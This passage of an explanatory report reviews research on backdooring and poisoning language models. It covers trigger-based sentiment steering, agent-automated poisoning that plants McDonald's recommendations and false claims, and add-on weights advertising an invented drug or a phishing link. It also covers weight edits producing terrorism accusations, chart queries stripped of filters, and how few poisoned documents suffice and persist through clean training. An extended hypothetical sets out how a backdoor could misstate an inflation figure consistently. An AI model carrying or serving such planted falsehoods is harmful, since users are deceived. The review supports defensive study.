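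The averages also obscure a sharp increase in negativity between poisoning rates of 50% and 100%. With supervised fine-tuning, negativity stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 at rates up to 50%, but at 100% it rose to 0.24 for abortion, 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI. At 100%, the training data contains only hostile answers on one subject and no normal answers on others, so the model might have become hostile in general. Das and colleagues measured general knowledge but not the tone of answers on other subjects, so their results don't show whether this was a backdoor or a general change in tone.

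The developer's extra freedom made little difference to virtual prompt injection. With hostile answers alone, negativity about OpenAI was 0.51 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0.49 at 100%.

The unaltered model scored 0.46 on MMLU, which tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Most backdoored models scored within 0.05 of that, and those with virtual prompt injection matched it exactly. The exception was direct preference optimisation, which produced the most negative result of all, 0.61 for Biden. That model scored 0.21 on MMLU, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, so nobody who ran a standard benchmark would want to use it.

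Das and colleagues repeated two of the attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The results were similar, with mean negativity between 0.18 and 0.22 compared with 0.12 for the unaltered model.

### Why hostility looks easier to plant than praise

Das and colleagues' attempts to make Llama 2 more positive had almost no effect. Their most successful attacks lowered negativity from 0.13 to 0.10, while direct preference optimisation raised it slightly on average, to 0.15.

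Das and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may have been positive to begin with, leaving little room to become more so, as Yan and colleagues had already suggested. Praise may also be harder for the model to learn. Das and colleagues measured the perplexity of the favourable and hostile training answers under the unaltered Llama 2, where higher perplexity means less predictable text. The favourable answers had higher perplexity on all three topics: 6.07 against 5.59 for abortion, 7.24 against 5.39 for Biden, and 7.53 against 6.03 for OpenAI. For the same question, the model also gave the hostile answer a higher probability than the favourable one.

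Hostile answers were more predictable for the model than favourable ones, which is odd because it normally gives friendly answers. The favourable training answers may have been more gushing than the model's usual style. Length could also matter. The probability of a whole answer falls with every word added, so if the favourable answers were longer, they would tend to look less probable regardless of their tone.

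A more basic problem with the scale is that GPT-5-nano was told 0 means no negativity, so a neutral answer and a glowing one could both score close to 0. A backdoor that turned balanced answers into advertisements might hardly change the score. This may partly explain why positive steering appeared to nearly fail.

The two earlier studies counted positive answers directly, and their results look different. The table below shows the share of answers with the intended tone before and after the attack. It also shows the increase as a percentage of the answers that didn't already have that tone. For example, 82.5% of the unaltered Alpaca's answers about Biden were positive, leaving 17.5% that could change. The attack raised the positive share by 10.5 points, which is 60% of that 17.5%.

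| Model and subject | Positive, before to after | Room used | Negative, before to after | Room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, BBC articles with the trigger | 41.2% to 65.3% | 41% | 58.8% to 73.6% | 36% |
| Alpaca 7B, Joe Biden | 82.5% to 93% | 60% | 0% to 44.5% | 45% |
| Alpaca 7B, OpenAI | 82% to 97% | 83% | 6% to 72% | 70% |
| Alpaca 7B, abortion | 35.5% to 73% | 58% | 10% to 32% | 24% |

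In all four cases, positive steering achieved a larger share of the possible change than negative steering did. For abortion and the news articles, it also changed more answers in total. Negative steering changed more answers about Biden and OpenAI because Alpaca already praised both in more than 80% of its answers.

This measure also has a weakness, because the answers that remain may be unusually easy or hard to change, but it is evidence against the idea that praise is generally difficult to plant. How the model already treats the subject is a better guide. A company with a good reputation has little to gain from a backdoor that praises it and a lot to lose from a rival's attack, while one side of a divisive issue could gain from either kind of backdoor.

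The positive backdoors also lowered answer quality less than the negative ones. The quality grade GPT-4 gave Alpaca's triggered answers about Biden fell by 0.7 points with the positive backdoor and by 2.0 with the negative one. The positive backdoor changed fewer answers about Biden, which could explain the smaller drop. On abortion, however, it changed more answers than the negative one, and the grade still fell less, by 0.7 points compared with 1.0.

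### Recommendations and reviews on newer models

In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer models than Alpaca and Llama 2, which were several generations old by 2026. They also automated the attacker's work with an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps. The agent proposes a trigger phrase that suits the subject, writes training examples containing it, checks whether each one sounds natural, revises or discards the bad ones and starts the training. For an attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 poisoned examples, the process took about 21 minutes and cost about 32 cents in computing.

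In the main commercial task, the trigger was the phrase "fast food" and the payload was a recommendation of McDonald's. Users type this word trigger on their own, as they do a company name. Li and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 normal ones and tested each model on 50 new prompts containing the phrase. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Model | 10 poisoned examples | 100 poisoned examples | 200 poisoned examples |
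|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 46.3% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8% | 82.5% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.1% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | not reported | 99.9% |

These rates are much higher than those for political sentiment, but the payload is also easier to produce. An answer counts as a success if it mentions McDonald's naturally, so a list of five restaurant chains that included it would pass. An unaltered assistant would often name McDonald's when asked about fast food, but the published results compare the attack only with other attacks. The results with ten poisoned examples give a rough baseline. Qwen named McDonald's in 31% of cases after that training, so its normal rate was probably no higher. If so, the rise to 95% is large, but smaller than the headline figure suggests.

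The small test set is another reason to be cautious about differences of a few points. With 50 prompts, each answer changes the score by two percentage points in a single pass, so a figure such as 99.9% must come from more than one pass.

Using an agent lowered the cost of the attack and made the triggers look more natural in the training data, but it didn't make the backdoor more reliable than hand-designed attacks did. With 200 examples on Llama 3.1, four hand-designed methods reached success rates between 95% and 99%. Li and colleagues also report a single success rate of 98.7% on a political-bias task with 200 poisoned examples, but they give no baseline, so it is hard to compare with the Biden results.

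These experiments give little reason to think that larger models resist this kind of steering. GPT-4o was as easy to steer towards McDonald's as models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had found a slightly weaker effect in a larger version of BART, with 61% of triggered summaries positive compared with 66% for the small version, but both versions are tiny by current standards. All the models attacked in these four studies were released by early 2025, so the rates may not apply to the systems people use in late 2026.

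In a harder task, Qwen2.5-14B reviewed scientific papers. The trigger was a phrase in the paper's abstract, and the payload was a "strong accept" verdict whatever the paper's quality. A dishonest author could easily insert this trigger, since authors write their own abstracts. Li and colleagues first trained the model on real reviews from a machine learning conference, then on a mixture containing poisoned ones. The backdoor produced the verdict 8% of the time when the poisoning rate was 10%, and 56% when it was 50%. When they skipped the first stage and taught the model to review papers and obey the trigger at the same time, the success rate stayed below 23%.

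They suggest that a short phrase has less influence when the input is as long as a whole paper. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summarisation experiments offer some support, since the effect of a trigger depended on where in the article it appeared. If they are right, a trigger that works well in a one-line question may be much less reliable when a user pastes in a long document.

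## Experiments that make a model state false facts and figures

A false figure replaces a fact rather than changing how it comes across, as slanted wording does. Even a very small replacement can reverse the conclusion a reader draws.

Suppose pay in Norland rose by 3.5% over the past year and prices rose by 3.1%. Real pay, which is pay adjusted for inflation, rose by about 0.4%. A worker whose salary rose from 40,000 to 41,400 crowns needed 41,240 to keep up with prices, so she is 160 crowns better off. If a backdoored assistant gives the inflation rate as 4.1%, she would seem to have needed 41,640 crowns, and real pay would seem to have fallen by about 0.6%.

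The assistant's sentence about inflation differs from the true one by a single digit, so a test for hostile or flattering language would miss the change. The assistant doesn't have to say that workers are worse off, because a user who subtracts one number from the other will conclude this. Any false rate above 3.5% would lead to the same conclusion, so the attacker can choose one that looks believable.

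A false statistic has to meet stricter requirements than a hostile tone. The model must give the same wrong number each time, leave figures for other countries and years unchanged, and keep using 4.1% when the user asks a related question. Researchers have tested these requirements separately, with payloads such as a false claim about a company, an advertisement for an invented drug and a corrupted chart. None of these payloads was an official economic statistic.

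### A false claim attached to a subject

*AutoBackdoor*, the 2025 study that used an AI agent to plant recommendations of McDonald's, also included a test of false facts. Li and colleagues trained models to claim, when asked about AI companies, that McDonald's is a famous one. The set-up matched the fast-food test, with 1,000 normal examples and 50 new prompts. The table shows the attack success rate, and its last column is for a hand-designed attack that taught the same claim with a fixed, unusual word at the start of the prompt.

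| Model | 10 false examples | 100 false examples | 200 false examples | 100 false examples, fixed word at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 95.3% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.1% | 43.7% | 63.1% | 88.2% |

Li and colleagues describe 100 false examples as a poisoning rate of 10%, although they make up about 9% of the combined 1,100.

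These rates are easier to interpret than the ones for fast food. An unaltered assistant would rarely list McDonald's among AI companies, so nearly all of the 95% on Llama must come from the attack. The scoring is just as loose, though, so a true remark about McDonald's use of AI might count as a success.

Qwen is the exception, making the false claim only 44% of the time after 100 examples, even though it recommended McDonald's for fast food 82% of the time. The claim itself can't fully explain the low rate, since Qwen made it 88% of the time when the trigger was a fixed word at the start. The three other hand-designed attacks reached only 47% to 53%, so the kind of trigger seems to matter more for Qwen than for the other two models. Li and colleagues write that their method outperformed two of those three on Qwen, but in their own results it did slightly worse than both.

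GPT-4 graded the backdoored models' answers to general questions at about 7.1 out of 10. The study gives no grade for the unaltered models, so it isn't clear whether the training made the answers worse. It also reports success rates of 98.2% for medical misinformation and 97.9% for financial fraud, with 200 poisoned examples each. These are single figures without a baseline, and they add little to the results for McDonald's.

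The experiment measures how reliably training can make a model state a falsehood about a subject. It does not test whether anyone would be deceived, and few users would believe that McDonald's is a famous AI company.

### An advertised drug in a set of add-on weights

In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether add-on weights could make a model repeat a particular name. Add-on weights come in a small file that leaves the original model unchanged and adds a correction to its large tables of numbers. Each correction is the product of two thin tables. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 table holds a million numbers, but two thin tables measuring 1,000 by 10 hold only 20,000 in total. Someone with a good gaming computer can train a file like this.

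The medical test used ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese and English model from 2023, and 10,000 medical questions and answers in Chinese. The trigger was a sentence asking for an effective drug, and the payload was a sentence recommending a made-up drug, "XYZ", from a company called "ABC". With 100 poisoned examples (a poisoning rate of 1%), the drug's name appeared in more than 92.5% of triggered answers.

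Only the simplest method Dong and colleagues tried on this model, pasting the same advertising sentence into every poisoned answer, came near that rate. When GPT-3.5 instead rewrote each answer to fit the advertisement in naturally, the success rate at 1% fell below 20%. They point out that between 90% and 97% of the rewritten advertising sentences were different from one another, so the model had few repeated phrases to memorise. They also suspect that GPT-3.5 followed the rewriting instructions less well in Chinese. On LLaMA models in English, the rewritten examples worked better than the pasted ones.

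Every Chinese example used the same drug name, but that wasn't enough when the surrounding words varied. Someone planting a false inflation rate could have the same problem. The model would learn a stock sentence more easily, but a suspicious reader would also be more likely to notice it repeated across answers.

In the LLaMA experiments, the backdoor made the model produce a link to a phishing website, which isn't a false statement, so the results bear on misinformation only indirectly. They show that an attacker can corrupt a popular add-on without having the data its maker used. Dong and colleagues first trained a separate add-on so heavily that it produced the link even when it shouldn't. They then added its numbers to those of a harmless add-on. The combined add-on still produced the link when the attacker wanted it, but was less likely to do so at other times. On the 13-billion-parameter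 model with 5% poisoned data, this method raised the attack's success rate from about 50% to nearly 100%.

The payload almost never appeared without its trigger. The highest false activation rate was 0.78% for ChatGLM2 and 0.97% for the LLaMA models. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by at most 0.04. Scores on a set of truthfulness tests changed little and sometimes improved, so a user who picked an add-on for its truthfulness score could choose the compromised one.

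The researchers also asked 30 volunteers to compare answers from two compromised models with answers from clean versions. The volunteers slightly preferred the compromised models and could hardly identify them. None of the ten questions contained the trigger, so the test supports the claim about clean performance but doesn't show whether a patient would notice the advertisement.

### False content that the model composes itself

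Both of those attackers chose the false statement in advance. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead planted a theme and let the model write the details.

They edited the weights directly. Their method treats some layers of a language model as a kind of lookup table. A pattern in the text acts as a key, k, and the layer's weights, W, convert it into a value, v, which represents what the model associates with that pattern. The edit looks for new weights that make the following total as small as possible:

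Σ ‖Wk − v‖² over the existing associations + Σ ‖Wk − v‖² over the planted ones

The first sum grows if the edit damages what the layer already stores, and the second grows if the edit fails to attach the new content to the trigger. The whole process took between 37 seconds and about four minutes.

The trigger was a single word added to the user's instruction. A second language model suggested words that would fit, and the researchers picked the one that disturbed the sentence least. The edit tied the payload to the pair formed by that word and the one before it, to make the trigger word alone less likely to activate it.

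On Llama-2-7b-chat, the planted content appeared in 92% to 98% of triggered news summaries. On a set of factual questions, the rate was 94% in most runs but fell to 63% with the largest number of editing samples. The false activation rate never exceeded 1.4% and was usually below 0.5%. Clean performance barely changed. Summaries scored about 27 on the single-word version of ROUGE, down from 28, and accuracy on the factual questions rose from 34% to 35%.

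The results were less clear for a second model, Baichuan2-7b-chat. Its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive is listed as 89.9% before the edit and 70.75% after, though Qiu and colleagues say it continued to perform well. If those numbers are right, an ordinary accuracy test would have shown that the model had changed.

The payloads were about terrorism and violence. In one case the model began a normal summary of a story about a former baseball pitcher, then called him dangerous and said he should be arrested. Sometimes the model repeated the planted phrase in full and continued from there, and other times it omitted the phrase and wrote about real terrorist attacks. Because the outputs vary, investigators can't rely on searching for one sentence.

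It also means the attacker gives up control of the exact claim. Two users could receive different accusations, and comparing them would raise suspicion. An attacker who wants the model to state a figure of 4.1% needs those exact digits every time, so a high success rate for a theme doesn't guarantee one for a specific figure.

The scoring may also overstate the method's success rate. Qiu and colleagues first searched the answers for keywords, then had GPT-4 check the answers that didn't match, and finally had people review any that remained. The later steps could turn failures into successes, but nobody rechecked the answers already counted as successes.

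### Charts that answer a different question

A chart can mislead people even if every number in it is genuine. Some office software lets users type a request such as "show Visa payments by date". A model turns the request into a database query, and the software draws a chart from the results. In *VisPoison*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind *AutoBackdoor*, planted backdoors in models of this kind.

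One of their payloads drew a bar chart even when the user had asked for another type. This can make the data harder to read, but the numbers stay correct. A second payload added an impossible condition to the query, so no chart appeared. The third, which comes closest to a falsified figure, added an always-true alternative to the query's filter, so the filter no longer excluded anything.

In one example, a user asks for payments made with Visa. The correct chart has bars for four dates. The corrupted query returns payments made by any method, so its chart has bars for fourteen dates. All of those payments are real and the database contains no errors, but anyone who reads the chart as a record of Visa payments will overestimate them.

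The table shows how often this third payload appeared and the share of ordinary requests for which the model wrote exactly the right query. In each case, half of the training examples were poisoned.

| Model | Success rate, removed filter | Clean accuracy, before to after |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Vis | 75.3% | 66.9% to 66.9% |
| Transformer | 80.4% | 71.9% to 71.2% |
| ncNet | 100% | 79.6% to 79.7% |
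| CodeT5 | 100% | 89.9% to 92.3% |
| RGVisNet | 99.2% | 83.1% to 84.8% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues report that the attacks still worked well at a poisoning rate of 10%, and that clean accuracy changed little at any of the rates they tried. The models in the table are specialised and much smaller than a general chatbot. The task also makes the attack easier, because a query has a rigid format and the payload is a short addition in a predictable place.

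The researchers designed the payload that removes a filter to steal data, so its trigger was a set of meaningless strings that ordinary users would never type. For the other two payloads, the trigger was the first word of the request, which users can type by accident. The word that produced the wrong type of chart began 5.9% of the requests in the dataset. These first-word triggers worked at least 93% of the time, so there is no obvious reason why one couldn't also remove a filter, but the experiments didn't test that combination.

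### What this implies for an official statistic

The same trick would work for a false inflation rate. A model with access to Norland's official data could request food prices instead of all prices, or the figure for an earlier month. If food prices rose by 4.1%, the assistant would present that official figure as the overall inflation rate. A user who searched the statistics office's website for "4.1%" would find it there.

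These experiments suggest that a backdoor could make a model misstate one published figure. Small models learned to attach a false claim to a subject and to reproduce an exact name or link, without changing most of their other answers. A number is also a short piece of text, and the results give no reason to think it would be harder to plant than a drug's name.

The tests didn't cover figures that are updated regularly, as many official statistics are. Inflation figures change every month, so a memorised 4.1% would soon be out of date. An attacker who wanted the lie to last would have to plant a rule, such as adding one point to the current true rate. The model would then need the true rate and would have to do the sum correctly each time, which is a different task from repeating a fixed phrase.

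Many assistants also look up recent figures instead of relying on memory. If the search returns the correct figure, say 3.1%, the backdoor has to override a number that is already in the model's context. The tests on McDonald's, the invented drug and the terrorism theme all relied on what was stored in the weights. The chart experiments suggest that an attacker could get around this problem by corrupting the lookup itself.

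An inflation backdoor would also need a tougher test for false activation. Dong and colleagues counted how often the drug's name appeared in answers to questions without the trigger, and Qiu and colleagues ran the same tasks without the trigger word. An inflation backdoor would have to distinguish between much more similar questions, such as those about this year's rate and last year's, or Norland's rate and its neighbour's. If it failed, users would see wrong figures for places and periods the attacker did not mean to target.

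### Medical misinformation without a trigger

An attacker can teach a model false information without using a trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The poisoned models became more likely to produce harmful medical statements, but they scored as well as unpoisoned ones on standard medical benchmarks, where a few wrong answers barely change the average score.

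The false text was about medical subjects, and it affected what the model wrote whenever those subjects came up, without a separate trigger phrase. To a patient asking about one of them, this would look much like a topic trigger. But it is data poisoning without a backdoor, so it has no attack success rate or false activation rate in the usual sense. The harm is the increase in bad answers over an unpoisoned model, which may also give some.

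The researchers also tried screening the answers themselves. Their method extracts the medical claims from an answer, compares them with a knowledge graph (a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases), and flags those that don't match. The method doesn't require knowing how the model was trained or whether it has a trigger, so it should work equally well against backdoors, hallucinations and poisoned data.

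A similar screen could catch a false inflation rate by comparing it with a table of official figures. The table would need frequent updates, and the screen would have to check the country, period and type of inflation. Otherwise it could accept the rate for food prices when the model presents it as the overall rate.

### Whether a planted fact survives follow-up questions

A user who is told that inflation is 4.1% may then ask whether pay has kept up or how sure the assistant is. If the model goes back to the true figure of 3.1%, the user might notice the contradiction. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly models hold on to implanted facts. Their models had no trigger, so the false fact was always present, but the results help show what a payload would have to withstand.

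They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Like the false inflation rate, this changes only one digit in the sentence.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a false fact. The first put a persuasive description of it in the system prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, edited the model's weights directly. The third trained the model on a wide range of machine-written documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all treated the false fact as true. The researchers had to mix ordinary web pages into this training data, because otherwise the false fact appeared in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

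The first set of tests checked whether the model applied the false fact when not asked about it directly. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one. Models trained on documents and models given the persuasive prompt generally used the false fact, while directly edited models mostly didn't.

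The next set of experiments put the model under pressure. The researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage containing the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

Models given the persuasive prompt often abandoned the false fact here, and direct editing also did poorly. Models trained on documents usually maintained the false fact and sometimes argued for it, citing supporting details from the documents. In further tests on Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, more time to reason didn't reliably remove facts implanted through document training.

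Believable false facts, such as invented recent events and subtle technical errors, held up much better than claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to check a passage for errors. A slightly wrong inflation rate is also believable, and if the figure came out after the model's original training, nothing in that training would contradict it.

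The rates published by Slocum and colleagues exclude answers that didn't clearly favour either version of the fact. On open-ended questions about events after the model's training cut-off, the model trained on documents declined to answer about 20% and the unaltered model about 50%. The rates cover only the questions each model answered, so a user who asks about recent inflation might get a refusal more often than the charts suggest.

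The weak results for direct editing with AlphaEdit may not apply to *MEGen*, which used a different editing method. But *MEGen* counted only whether the planted content appeared in a single answer, so its 94% success rate doesn't show that the model would keep stating the claim when challenged or apply it elsewhere. A distributor who wants a model to keep stating a falsehood throughout a conversation probably needs to train it on many documents, which takes more work than a four-minute edit.

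Follow-up questions could also help an investigator find the source of a false figure. If the assistant abandons the 4.1% figure when challenged, a hidden instruction from the operator becomes a more likely explanation than thorough training. This wouldn't be proof, since a model with a poorly trained backdoor could also abandon it.

An attacker who uses a topic trigger also needs it to recognise every follow-up on the same subject, including questions that never mention inflation. For instance, the user could ask for Norland's price index this year and last year. If the assistant answers 123.7 and 120.0, the user can see that prices rose by 3.1% and that the earlier answer was wrong. To keep the answers consistent, the backdoor would have to falsify the index, real pay, real interest rates and anything else that someone could use to work out the true figure.

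## Experiments on how much poisoned data is needed and whether retraining removes its effect

Teaching a model to falsify every figure connected with Norland's inflation would take many training examples, and an outside attacker may be able to supply only a few. The developer will also keep training the model on clean data, which could undo the attack.

The difficulty of the attack depends on whether it requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. If an attacker must poison 0.1% of the documents, that means supplying 100,000 for a collection of 100 million, but 10 million for a collection of 10 billion. If 250 documents are enough in both cases, a larger collection does not make the attack harder.

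### Gibberish from 250 documents

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), the team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each model's training data also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to teach it to write gibberish after a particular string of characters.

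The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

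Nobody would believe gibberish, and it is also a much easier payload to produce than a persuasive falsehood. Any random output counts as a success, whereas an inflation backdoor has to produce one particular number in a sensible sentence.

Souly and colleagues also tested two payloads that require coherent text. In the first, the trigger made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They tried poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the rate. More poisoned examples were needed when many of them appeared in the same training step. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

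The second payload, planted in Llama 3.1 8B through fine-tuning, was compliance with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

### Planted preferences after clean training

Instruction and preference training come after pre-training and might overwrite what a model learned from poisoned data. Souly and colleagues didn't test this on the models they trained from scratch. But when they continued training Pythia on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

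In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then trained the models on clean instruction and preference data.

In one test, the researchers planted false beliefs without a trigger. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas or California is larger. The poisoned documents were conversations in which an assistant always preferred the chosen product or gave the wrong answer. The researchers had 50 questions for each pair and kept ten for testing.

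To score a model, they compared the probabilities it gave to two prepared answers. The attack succeeded on a printer question if

p(answer favouring HP) > p(answer favouring Epson)

This measures which answer the model favours, but not by how much. A tiny shift in probability can turn a failure into a success, while a large shift that stops just short of the threshold still counts as a failure.

After all the clean training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues show the size of the increase only in charts, whose scale ends at 25 percentage points. They also print an answer from the 7-billion-parameter model that describes Texas as slightly smaller than California, although Texas is more than 60% larger. The planted comparison also led the model to give false areas of 121,500 square miles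 for Texas and 126,500 for California.

A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens here. If one model learned all 100 comparisons and each got an equal share, that would be a million tokens per comparison. The amount of poison needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only for the attack that makes models produce gibberish, and its effect still survived clean training at 0.001%. Their attempt to make models comply with harmful requests failed even before clean training began, because the models couldn't write coherent replies to those requests.

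A later study found that clean training removed much more of a planted preference. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the product test with three pairs of companies, on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias, and those with at least 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

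### A planted command that clean training did not remove

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions found a much more durable effect with a different payload. They pre-trained Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned, then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

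The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear in a user's own request. The table shows results after three stages of clean training. Each figure is the share of triggered requests for which the model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
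|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last, so the later stages did not lower it. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and the model's general ability matched an unpoisoned model's.

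Counting 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be in a single conversation. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, a chance of about 8% would produce the 92.7% figure. Hu and colleagues justify the measure on the grounds that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one to work. That makes sense for taking over a computer, but a propagandist needs to reach many people, each of whom may read only one answer.

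The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. When they were sample conversations in which the assistant gave the command, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate with the file-path trigger was only 3.2%. The 92.7% rate came from documents such as software notes that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves a false belief uncorrected. If so, clean training may also fail to remove misinformation, since an ordinary false article presents its claim as a fact too.

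However, the attack used far more than 250 documents, since a poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponded to about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts produced it. With 50,000 documents, it did so on 0.8% of requests, a difference Hu and colleagues attributed to noise because they trained only one model at each of these lower poisoning rates. Ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed therefore had only a slight effect after clean training.

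### False statements that compete with true ones

Changing an answer that a model already gets right may take more poisoned data than teaching it a response to a meaningless string. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested this in *Layer of Truth* using continued pre-training, which developers use to update an existing model with newer text.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts, some of them numerical. For example, the true statements gave gold's atomic number as 79, and the false ones gave it as 78. The statements imitated news articles, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other kinds of writing.

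| Share of the statements that were false | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match the detailed results. The shares also can't be compared with the poisoning rates in the other studies, because the training text contained only statements about the chosen facts. A 10% share means that one in ten of those statements was false, whereas the 0.1% in Zhang and colleagues' study was a share of all the text the model was trained on.

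The share of unclear answers stayed mostly between 25% and 35%, so the models mainly gave false answers in place of correct ones rather than becoming less certain. The damage also extended beyond the chosen facts. Scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, and late in training the models' explanations for their false answers turned into repetition and fragments. A developer running ordinary tests would probably notice these problems.

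Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents containing false facts, such as the wrong baking temperature for cakes. The models typically began to adopt a false fact after roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though less plausible facts needed more. Using more varied documents also helped implant implausible facts. For one such fact, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, while keeping the total amount of training the same, reduced a belief score from 80% to 50%.

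Adding more documents eventually does little to increase a model's belief in a false fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and measured a belief rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents containing a fact generally helped a model learn it, but not always, and that a model sometimes learned a fact even after the researchers had removed the relevant documents.

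### Whether the number or the share matters

The success of the gibberish and language-switching attacks depended on the number of poisoned examples, while false answers about gold and other facts became more common as the share of false statements rose. This may be because clean text contradicts some kinds of poisoned data but not others.

Ordinary text doesn't show what should follow an invented trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the attacker taught the model, whereas a true statement about gold's atomic number contradicts the false one. The clean data in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment didn't contradict the attacker's training either. As they increased it a hundredfold, they added ordinary requests and helpful answers, not examples of the model refusing a request that contained the trigger.

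The *Layer of Truth* results fit this explanation, although the number and share of false statements rose together in the main comparison. The full training run covered about 48,000 statements, so a 10% share means about 4,800 false ones, and these led to false answers only 5–9% of the time. When every statement was false, the models' preferences had visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps, or about 4,000 statements. A similar number of false statements seems to have had a larger effect when the training data contained no true ones. The comparison is only rough because the two measurements come from different points in training.

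Graf and colleagues' results also suggest that the poisoned share of the training data matters for planted preferences. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a poisoning rate of 0.1% the smallest model saw about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and the largest about 52 million. Before instruction tuning, the two were about equally biased. If only the number of poisoned tokens mattered, the largest model should have been far more biased, unless the smallest was already as biased as it could get.

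The effect of false statistics may depend most on the proportion of statements on the same subject that are false. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 pages giving a false inflation rate for Norland. If only 50 other pages give the true rate, 83% of the pages are false. For a large country with 50,000 accurate pages, the same 250 would make up 0.5%. This remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments varied the numbers of true and false statements independently. The hypothesis would help explain how poisoning as little as 0.001% of all training tokens could affect a model's medical answers, since the poisoned tokens may have been a much larger share of the text on the chosen medical subjects.

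The answer may also change with the amount of poison used in the same attack. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which each training example affects one of many separate parts. When poison is scarce, most parts receive none, but when it is plentiful, every part receives many clean and poisoned examples and chance differences average out. The theory predicts that the attack's effect grows differently under different conditions, so a rule measured at one level of poisoning may fail at another.

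### Larger models

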